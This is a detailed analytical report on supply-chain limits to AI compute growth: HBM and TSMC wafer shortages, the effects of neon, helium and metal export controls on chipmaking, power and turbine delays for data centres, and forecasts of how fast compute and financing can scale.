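The four designers' share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter, and reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the initial jump came about because Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect and then largely stopped buying it. AI chips also began to carry much more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in its H100. The 97% figure is less certain than the annual figure of 90%, because Epoch assumes that Nvidia acquired most of its year-end stock of memory in the last quarter.

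The designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold in 2025, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, although the whole HBM market did not quite double. They made up the difference by buying memory that other buyers, especially in China, would have used. They cannot do this again on the same scale, since they already use nearly all HBM. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

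Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. By April 2026, the three large producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their supply for the year (The Economist, *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*). In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the shortage would be worst in 2027 and last at least until the end of the decade (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030.

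Reports differ on how much of that future supply SK Hynix has already sold. Schoon (2026) reports in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* that the company is sold out through 2029. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that, according to the company's earnings presentation, long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both could be true if SK Hynix also counts looser promises from customers as sales, but the signed agreements are better evidence.

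SK Hynix has an incentive to predict a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts. But its profits strongly suggest that memory is scarce now. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80%. Such margins should attract investment, and SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year, a third more than in 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and even its EUV machines.

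Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. Sherri Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes their concern that record spending on AI data centres could lead to oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. But a glut caused by falling demand, as customers slowed their own expansion, would be poor evidence that memory makers can expand quickly.

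### Leading-edge logic became tight in 2026

AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. TSMC's lines were busy, but an AI company that wanted more wafers could try to outbid a phone maker, while almost no buyers outside AI were left to outbid for HBM. Epoch expected logic to become a more serious constraint as Nvidia moved to 3 nm with Rubin, its next generation of chips.

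In late 2025, TSMC's Wei described the company's capacity at 7 nm and below as "about three times short" of what customers needed, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025). In June 2026, he told reporters that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" and that TSMC was also short of chipmaking equipment. He said restrictions were "everywhere" in the AI supply chain, but he expected supply and demand to balance eventually (Lisa Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

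In October 2026, TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances and the supply of electricity, according to Park (2026), writing in Korean for the news site iNews24. Park also reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Zheng (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reports a more cautious answer from Wei, who said that the gap was still large but that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

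TSMC expects to double its output of 2 nm chips in 2027. It has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to Zhang, who covered the same call for Wallstreetcn. They include an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028. In the past, TSMC's total capacity has grown by only about 5–9% a year, although its leading-edge output has grown much faster.

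### How a shortage and fast growth can coexist

A shortage means that buyers want more than manufacturers can supply at current prices, so supply can be growing quickly or slowly during one. Suppose supply and demand start equal, then each year supply grows 2.5-fold and demand triples. After two years, manufacturers make more than six times as many chips, but customers want nine times as many, so almost a third of the demand goes unmet.

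Demand for AI chips seems to have outgrown supply in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. The price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and April 2026. Rents for older chips normally fall as better ones arrive, so this rise is good evidence that customers could not get enough of the newer chips.

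Computing power can also grow faster than the supply of any component, because new designs get more out of each one. Nvidia, AMD and Google together used about 287,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 513,000 in 2025, an increase of nearly 80%. The amount of new computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024. These figures do not cover exactly the same companies or months, but computing power per wafer appears to have risen by roughly 50%. Similarly, the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power that this spending can buy grows about 2.2-fold a year.

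Epoch's 2.5-fold figure is based on chips' peak computing speed, which is not always what limits their usefulness. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Its new measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the component shortage held back useful capacity less than the sales figures suggest.

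A leading developer can also increase its computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of that stock at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production. Epoch estimates that AI investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double annually for the quadrupling to continue.

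### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Epoch estimated in March that AI chip designers used about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, so they had room to take capacity from other industries. If total output stayed the same and they outbid all other buyers, their share could double three times, to 96%. That would give them eight times as many wafers without any new fabs.

The designers' use of these wafers roughly doubled in 2025. At that pace, three doublings would take a little under three years, about as long as TSMC needs to build a fab and begin production. The designers had much less room to expand their use of packaging and HBM. Taking all the remaining supply in 2025 would have given them only 15% more packaging capacity and 11% more HBM.

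AI companies can afford to bid high for logic wafers. Logic makes up only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so doubling the price of wafers would raise that cost by about 13%. Epoch estimates that the components of Nvidia's H200 cost $3,480 and assumes in its sales data that the chip sells for about $25,000. A phone maker would find it much harder to absorb a doubling of wafer prices.

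In practice, there is room for fewer than three doublings, because some of the other 88% of wafers become network chips and server processors, which AI data centres also need. Phone and PC makers also have contracts, and TSMC may not want to lose customers who will still buy chips if the AI boom ends. Designers can use extra logic only if they also have enough memory and packaging.

Wafers from different processes are not interchangeable either. TSMC and its competitors made about 1.4 million wafers at 3 nm in 2025, of the 3.8 million total. If all AI chips had moved to 3 nm that year, they would have needed more than a quarter of those wafers, so AI chip production could have doubled fewer than two times before using them all. Some of the switch to AI chips may also have happened already. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other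 powerful processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, compared with 21% for smartphones.

The calculation is too pessimistic in other respects. Leading-edge output grew by about half in 2025, and newer chips provide more computing power per wafer. Memory supply may also have more room to grow than the HBM figures suggest. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and at the end of 2024 it made up only 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. Memory makers could shift more of their production to HBM, but this would leave less for phones and PCs. The memory shortage is already affecting both industries, and Wei expects some PC makers to put less memory in their machines.

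### What each side can claim

Money has not removed the bottlenecks, which supports the view that they will slow AI. Buyers have accepted very high prices for memory and offered to pay for the factories, yet SK Hynix still expects shortages in 2030. Easing one shortage has also tended to expose another. When TSMC expanded packaging in 2025, a shortage of HBM limited how many more AI chips could be made.

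Growth fell from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then, but this is weaker evidence for their view. Sixfold growth is easier from a small base, and sustaining it would have required far more money as well as more chips. Epoch sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Their opponents can answer that the computing power of AI chips sold grew more than sixfold every two years despite some of the worst shortages in the chip industry's history. Even if growth would have been faster without the shortages, that would do little to reassure a rival or a regulator. Shortages could last until 2030, as forecast, and such growth could still continue for several more years.

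Neither side can be sure how the industry would respond to a sudden jump in demand, such as AGI might cause. The closest precedent is 2023, when manufacturers increased sales of computing power sixfold in a year. But they had more spare supply then. In 2024, the four designers still left a third of the world's HBM to other buyers, and by the end of 2025 they left almost none. To match the 2023 increase today, manufacturers would have to wait for memory makers to build new lines or take still more capacity away from phones and PCs.

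## Do shortages of materials stop chip production?

Two wars since 2022 have each cut off a third to a half of the world's supply of a gas that chipmakers need, and China has restricted exports of metals that few other countries produce. Chipmakers have paid higher prices, but no leading-edge manufacturer has reported stopping a production line for lack of a material.

Shortages are still a danger, because a material can be essential even if it costs very little. A fab that runs out of one gas cannot use more of another ingredient instead, so the short-run elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero. The fab may then produce nothing, even if the missing material makes up less than 1% of its costs.

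### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

Neon is the main gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print all but the finest patterns on a chip. Newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines do not need neon, but deep-ultraviolet machines still print many layers of even the most advanced chips. The Royal Society of Chemistry estimates that these lasers account for around 70% of all neon use.

Air everywhere contains about 0.0018% neon, so any country could in principle distil its own, as R&D World points out. In practice, producers collect it as a by-product at steelworks, which already separate air to get oxygen. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both had halted production by 11 March. Tom's Hardware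 cited a Deutsche Bank estimate that companies typically kept three to four weeks of neon in stock. With half of deliveries still arriving, those stocks would have lasted six to eight weeks.

The stocks should have run out by May, yet chipmakers kept producing and global chip sales set a record that year. An earlier price spike had helped them prepare. Neon prices reportedly rose by over 600% after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, according to the US International Trade Commission, and laser makers responded with systems that used less neon or recycled it. New suppliers also appeared quickly. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers.

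### Helium since the start of the Iran war

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of it in 2025, a third of the world's output (Aris, 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex on 28 February 2026, and production there stopped two days later. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the loss would affect fabs within weeks. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reported a warning from the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their cryogenic equipment and revalidate suppliers, which could take months.

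Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. But TSMC said in April that it had safety stocks and bought helium from several suppliers in different regions. Both could be true if some of those suppliers were selling Qatari gas. By mid-July, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Sherri Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

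TSMC's revenue rose by 12% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the shutdown, and the company used slightly more of its capacity than in the first. It expected revenue to grow by another 12% in the third. These figures rule out a serious loss of output at TSMC, although smaller companies may have had more trouble. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers was rationing deliveries, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

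The helium shortage had not ended by then, and some governments had made it worse for other countries by limiting exports. Russia restricted helium exports in April, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026), and China temporarily banned them in July. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

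### What a fab would pay to keep running

Chipmakers can easily absorb such increases. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* quotes an executive at GlobalFoundries, a maker of less advanced chips, who expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off the company's profit margin each quarter.

TSMC made a gross profit of about $27 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $300 million a day, on revenue of $40.2 billion. If the shortage also took half a percentage point off TSMC's margin, it would cost about $200 million over the whole quarter, less than one day's gross profit. TSMC could pay more than a hundred times that amount before stopping production became cheaper. The real cost is probably below $200 million, because TSMC earns much more from each wafer than GlobalFoundries does. TSMC's leading-edge lines are also full, so it could not easily make up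 for a lost day.

This willingness to pay moves helium away from buyers who value it less, such as people filling party balloons. Suppliers may also choose which customers to supply first. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* predicted that they would face pressure to serve hospitals, defence customers and leading chipmakers before smaller fabs. Losing a third of the world's helium can therefore reduce advanced chip production by less than a third. But a high bid doesn't help if other buyers have little to give up or the seller refuses to sell.

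### China's controls on metals

China has refused to sell gallium and germanium to at least some customers. It makes 99% of the world's newly produced raw gallium and is the largest producer of germanium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium in radio chips, power electronics and lasers, and germanium mainly in optical fibres and infrared lenses. AI processors consist mostly of silicon, but data centres need lasers and fibres to connect thousands of chips.

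China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. The price of gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, before the ban. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025) reports that each export had to have a committed end use, which made it hard for foreign companies to rebuild their stocks. Licensing can therefore leave a country with less stock to draw on if a ban follows.

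*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) models a complete stop to China's net exports of both metals. It estimates the new prices and quantities, then assumes that American companies restore their old pattern of production as closely as they can. In the model, US output falls by $3.4 billion (range $1.7–9.0 billion), or about 0.01% of the economy. Semiconductor device makers would bear over 40% of the loss, according to Semiconductor Today. Nobody has good measurements of how supply and demand for these metals respond to price. The total might also understate the harm if a bottleneck stopped production of one vital product.

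Chipmakers use a group of metals called rare earths. Yttrium coatings protect the chambers where plasma etches wafers, cerium oxide polishes the wafers, and rare-earth magnets drive pumps and motors. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export certain rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that May. No comparable stoppage followed at a leading-edge fab, perhaps because fabs need much smaller quantities than carmakers.

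In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, including case-by-case approval of rare-earth exports for making chips at 14 nm and below. It suspended them in November, before most had taken effect, as part of a deal with the United States. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China's ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States is on hold until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China has kept other restrictions. Sales to American military users remained illegal, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and in June 2026 China denied export permits to ten US companies (Sadden, 2026). Chipmakers have not yet faced the strictest controls for long.

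### Glass cloth for AI chips

Demand for T-glass, a cloth of fine glass fibres, has outgrown supply, though nobody has cut that supply off. The cloth stiffens the substrate, the layer that connects a packaged chip to its circuit board. Large AI chips get hot, which would make an ordinary substrate expand and warp, but T-glass expands by only 2.8 parts per million for each degree of warming. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90% of it, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026).

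TrendForce reports that AI chips need larger substrates, and that manufacturers are doubling the T-glass cloth in the core layers to keep the substrates rigid. Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant, but Tom's Hardware says the extra cloth will take years to reach the market. In January 2026, analysts cited by Sherry Chen (2026) expected the shortage to last until at least late 2027. In April, TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecast no relief before mid-2027.

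Counterpoint Research expected substrate supply to fall 20% short of demand, with no new factories until 2027. If demand for substrates grows by 85% a year, as the supply of CoWoS packaging did in 2025, supply 20% below demand would match demand from about four months earlier. The shortage may last two years, but customers would stay about four months behind as long as the gap remained at 20%.

### When the buffers fail

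Chipmakers have four buffers against a shortage: stocks, recycling, other suppliers and redesign.

| Buffer | How soon it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Immediately | The shortage outlasts them |
| Recycling | After months of installing equipment | The material leaves the fab inside the product |
| Other suppliers | After weeks or months if they have spare output, years if they must build plants | One country or company makes nearly everything |
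| Redesign | Often after years | The substitute lowers yield or is just as scarce |

Stocks matter most because they give the other three time to take effect. Helium is hard to store because the liquid slowly boils away, even in insulated containers. The United States used to keep a large underground reserve of helium but finished selling it to a private company in 2024.

Recycling works for gases, such as neon, that pass through a machine and come out again. A fab that recovers 90% of its neon can run ten times as many lasers on the same deliveries. A fab cannot recover materials that it sells as part of the product, such as the glass in a substrate.

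Alternative suppliers respond slowly when a material is a by-product. Most gallium comes from plants that refine bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. A higher gallium price gives them little reason to refine more bauxite, because they earn most of their money from alumina. They can install equipment to extract the gallium they now discard, but this takes time, and the investment loses money if China lowers its prices again.

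Redesign is hard because each material has to work closely with the rest of the process. According to TrendForce, quartz glass cloth, a possible replacement for T-glass, resists heat even better but is so hard that it ruins drilling and lamination yields. Neon could replace helium for cooling, but a physicist quoted by Marketplace thought it might cost 10,000 times as much. The world also produces less than 1% as much neon as helium by volume, so there would not be nearly enough.

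### A lasting cut-off or a tenfold rise in demand

These shortages have caused delays ranging from almost none for neon and helium at the largest chipmakers to perhaps a few months for glass cloth. None has delayed leading-edge production by years.

The gas shortages are a poor guide to a deliberate, lasting cut-off. Producers outside Ukraine and Qatar had an incentive to sell more, and nobody was trying to stop chipmakers from buying from them. A hostile government could restrict several materials at once, wait until its rivals' stocks were low and punish countries that resold its exports. The gallium controls are a closer comparison. More than two years after they began, companies had announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but China still made 99% of new supply. The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of raw gallium a year, which would cost under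 $420 million at the October 2024 price, less than two days of TSMC's gross profit. Governments and chipmakers could easily afford to replace China's output, but they had little reason to hurry while they could still buy from it. A complete cut-off would give them a reason, and the delay to chip production would then depend on how long stocks lasted while new plants were being built.

A tenfold rise in demand would be harder to handle than any of these shocks. Existing suppliers would cover only a tenth of what chipmakers wanted, whereas in 2022 the remaining neon suppliers could still cover half. AI computing capacity could grow tenfold with a smaller increase in materials, because newer designs do more computing per wafer and AI companies can take wafers from other industries. They could take much less of inputs that go mainly into advanced packages, such as T-glass, because other industries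 use little of them.

The amount of helium underground would probably not limit supply. Fortune (2026) cites USGS estimates of about 40 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium worldwide, enough for roughly 200 years at the 2025 rate of production, or 20 years at ten times that rate. Producers would first have to build the wells, separation plants and cryogenic containers to deliver it.

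## Do data centres and electricity hold up deployment?

Some AI chips now wait in warehouses because the data centres meant for them lack electricity. A company that orders a large gas turbine today may not receive it until 2031. So far these problems have delayed the largest projects by months rather than years. The biggest sites kept growing quickly into 2026, partly because builders found faster ways to get power.

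### What a delivered chip still needs

A rack of AI chips needs electricity, cooling and a fast network before it can run. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which chillers or cooling towers have to remove, and the network lets thousands of chips work on one model. Epoch AI, which tracks construction from satellite images and permits, assumes that fitting out a building's interior, installing the racks and connecting the network takes about 150 days after the roof goes on. If the site has no cooling or power by then, Epoch doesn't count it as operating.

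Companies can draw electricity from the grid or build their own power plants, and many do both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, relies on its own gas generators at first and will add grid power later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most sites also keep diesel generators for emergencies.

Delays at this stage are expensive because the chips cost more than the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that runs the servers), including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, leaving a gigawatt of chips idle wastes about $500 million a month.

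### Chips in warehouses

The best evidence of idle chips comes from internal Amazon emails that Business Insider obtained. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division expected to receive $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026, and about $3 billion more each month, before it was ready to install them. Some sites had room for the racks but not enough power to turn them on. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting them into data centres.

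At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the racks due from August to October would need nearly 0.4 GW. Long Yue (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, puts Amazon's operating data-centre capacity in the United States at 13.9 GW. Even if all those racks were still in storage, the power they need would be less than 3% of that capacity, though they would hold a much larger share of Amazon's newest chips. The reports do not give the number of racks in storage or how long each one stays there.

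Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now takes them earlier to secure scarce hardware, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon calls this "best business practice". Some of the stock is therefore a precaution against the chip shortage, and Amazon might still hold a smaller reserve if it had plenty of power.

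Customers would use more chips if more were running. In October, renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $6 an hour, 40% more than at the low point in January, according to Long. Amazon's cloud managers promised in 2023 to end their capacity shortage by 2027, but they now expect demand to exceed capacity that year too. Amazon has difficulty finding workers as well as power. In West Texas, plumbers and electricians are so scarce that the company is paying to house them for the two or three years until the work is done.

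### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Gillett (2026) writes in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it where they need it. A large site needs a substation, transformers to bring down the voltage, and often new transmission lines. *Counting Atoms* estimates that a data centre's electrical infrastructure takes 18–36 months, about twice as long as the building.

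AI companies have asked to connect roughly 1,000 GW to the grid in the United States, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), but Epoch expects American AI data centres to use only 20–30 GW by late 2027. Most of the requests must therefore be speculative, duplicated or for projects many years away. They still lengthen the wait for serious projects if grid operators have to study them all.

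Companies that want their own gas plant also face a queue for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Seven months earlier, Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025) reported deliveries stretching into 2029. GE Vernova aimed to reach a rate of 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the July backlog would take almost six years to clear.

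Turbine production is growing, but manufacturers have been cautious. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive. By December the company planned to reach 24 GW a year by 2028, and EUCI reports a later plan for 30 GW in 2030, which an analyst thinks will depend on firmer orders. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* attributes the caution to the fact that, at normal profit margins, a turbine or transformer factory pays off only if demand lasts for 10–30 years. The turbine industry also had too many factories for much of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

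AI companies can afford high prices to skip the queue for gas turbines. One analyst put the price of American gas turbine orders at about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2025, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Paying double would cost an extra $2.5 billion, about as much as is lost by leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for five months. A data-centre company could gain by offering a utility twice the price for an early delivery slot. Its chips would run sooner, but another buyer would have to wait because no more turbines would be produced.

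Builders also use equipment they can get sooner. Small turbines derived from aircraft engines are less economical than large ones, but Strazik acknowledged that they suit data centres that need power quickly. Batteries can help where the grid is full for only a few hours a day, because a site can charge them at night and draw less from the grid at peak times. But running a 1 GW site on batteries for four hours would take 4 GWh of storage, and batteries would not help a site that lacked power all day.

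The buildings can also go up faster. TBPN Digest reports that Meta is putting data centres in tents and aims to finish each one in six months. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* describes factory-made modules from the developer Crusoe that arrive with power, cooling and racks installed and take as little as three months to deploy. Each module holds only about a megawatt, so a gigawatt site would need about a thousand.

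Permits and local opposition are harder to overcome with money. TechSpot reports that Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns that are fighting its data centres. That is less than 0.5% of its planned capital spending for 2026, which suggests that money is a smaller worry than time. Some of Amazon's power agreements have "use it or lose it" terms, so a project that a town delays for a few months could also lose its place on the grid. Epoch AI notes that full US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. Companies can avoid some of this delay by applying for permits before they have the money to build.

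### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, took 122 days to build a data centre in Memphis called Colossus and fill it with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch, such a project usually takes one to two years.

xAI avoided or postponed the slowest steps. It moved into a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had left, so it did not have to put up a building. It brought in gas turbines on trailers to run the chips while it waited for a bigger grid connection, and used Tesla batteries to smooth the sudden swings in power that a training run causes. It started running the turbines before it had an air-quality permit, and residents and environmental groups objected. xAI also bought its own chips after trying to work with Oracle's cloud business.

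Some of this is easy to copy. Other companies can also look for empty factories, and on-site gas has become common. But few empty factories are beside both a gas pipeline and a strong grid connection, and mobile turbines are in limited supply. Colossus was also small by today's standards. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 139 MW of IT power in September 2024. The largest site in November 2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

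xAI's next site, Colossus 2, is a better test of whether the speed can last at a larger scale. xAI planned to take 12 months to reach 1 GW, including cooling, when other companies' projects were taking up to 3.6 years. It appears to have needed about 16 months. That is a third longer than planned, but still very fast for a site several times the size of the first.

### How fast the largest sites have grown

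In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch varied the data to reflect possible errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines, so the pace had not slowed by mid-2026 and may have quickened.

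The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Computing has grown faster than power, so the largest sites have been getting about 40% more computing from each watt every year, mainly through better chips. A builder who could not get more electricity could therefore still add computing power by replacing old chips with new ones.

After Colossus 2 reached the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, Epoch did not expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expected two sites of around 3.5 million H100 equivalents to open within about two months of each other, returning growth to its trend. The size of the largest site rises in jumps because each record depends on a single project, so a gap of more than a year does not necessarily mean a slowdown.

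The dates of individual projects have slipped. In November 2025, Epoch forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Its later estimates cover IT power, so the comparison below assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 times at the other two, in line with Epoch's usual assumptions.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome implied by later estimates |
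|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed by late March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed between April and mid-June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | Probably still below in November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Probably still below in November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Passed by November |

Microsoft's Wisconsin site is also delayed. Epoch first expected it to be fully operational by September 2027 and now expects the second quarter of 2028. The delays across these projects range from roughly two to nine months, and none of the projects has stopped. The estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, so the two sites that seem not to have reached 1 GW may have been very close to it.

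### The forecast that growth will slow

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI predicted that AI companies' compute would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to build. They estimated how long a company must wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What limits the company | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
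| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, which is ten thousand times as much. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead time, but they acknowledge that the true figure could be much lower, perhaps four months.

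When Edelman and Ho wrote their forecast, OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, and its spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho think longer lead times would delay this until around 2035. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would pay for about 23 GW, ten times the planned size of the Wisconsin site, so the "trillion-dollar cluster" in their forecast would almost certainly be spread over many sites.

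Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or a little under two factors of ten, so under the rule the final project would take about two years longer than a project today. The rest of the five-year delay comes from investors. Edelman and Ho argue that nobody will risk hundreds of billions of dollars on uncertain returns at once. Investors will pay for one expansion, wait until the new models are on sale, and see what they earn before deciding on the next, so every increase in lead time also postpones all the later decisions.

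Delays build up over successive rounds of investment. Suppose each round multiplies compute by 2.2, the first takes a year, and each later round takes four months longer than the one before. Reaching a trillion dollars then takes a little over nine years, compared with a little over five if every round took a year. Counting from mid-2025, the date moves from late 2030 to late 2034, which is close to Edelman and Ho's forecast.

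If investors funded the next project while builders were still working on the last one, longer lead times would delay each project without slowing growth much. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how willing investors are to fund more projects before they see returns.

Edelman and Ho say they could be wrong if better benchmarks showed what a model will earn before anyone deploys it, or if a government paid for speed with an "AI Manhattan Project". They also limit the claim to a company's total compute. The largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies used a bigger share of their chips for training.

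### The forecast against 2026

Investors have committed money sooner than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the money before that revenue jumped in early 2026. About $15 billion of the loans went to five data-centre projects before construction began. The projects have different developers, so they can build 1.43 GW of capacity for Anthropic in parallel.

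However, lenders relied partly on guarantees from Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support to the data centres. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion without that protection. They release the chip money in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on racks arriving rather than on Anthropic showing a profit. Suppliers with large, steady incomes have therefore taken on much of the risk that was supposed to make investors wait. Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt, so this may work less well for a trillion dollars than for $50 billion.

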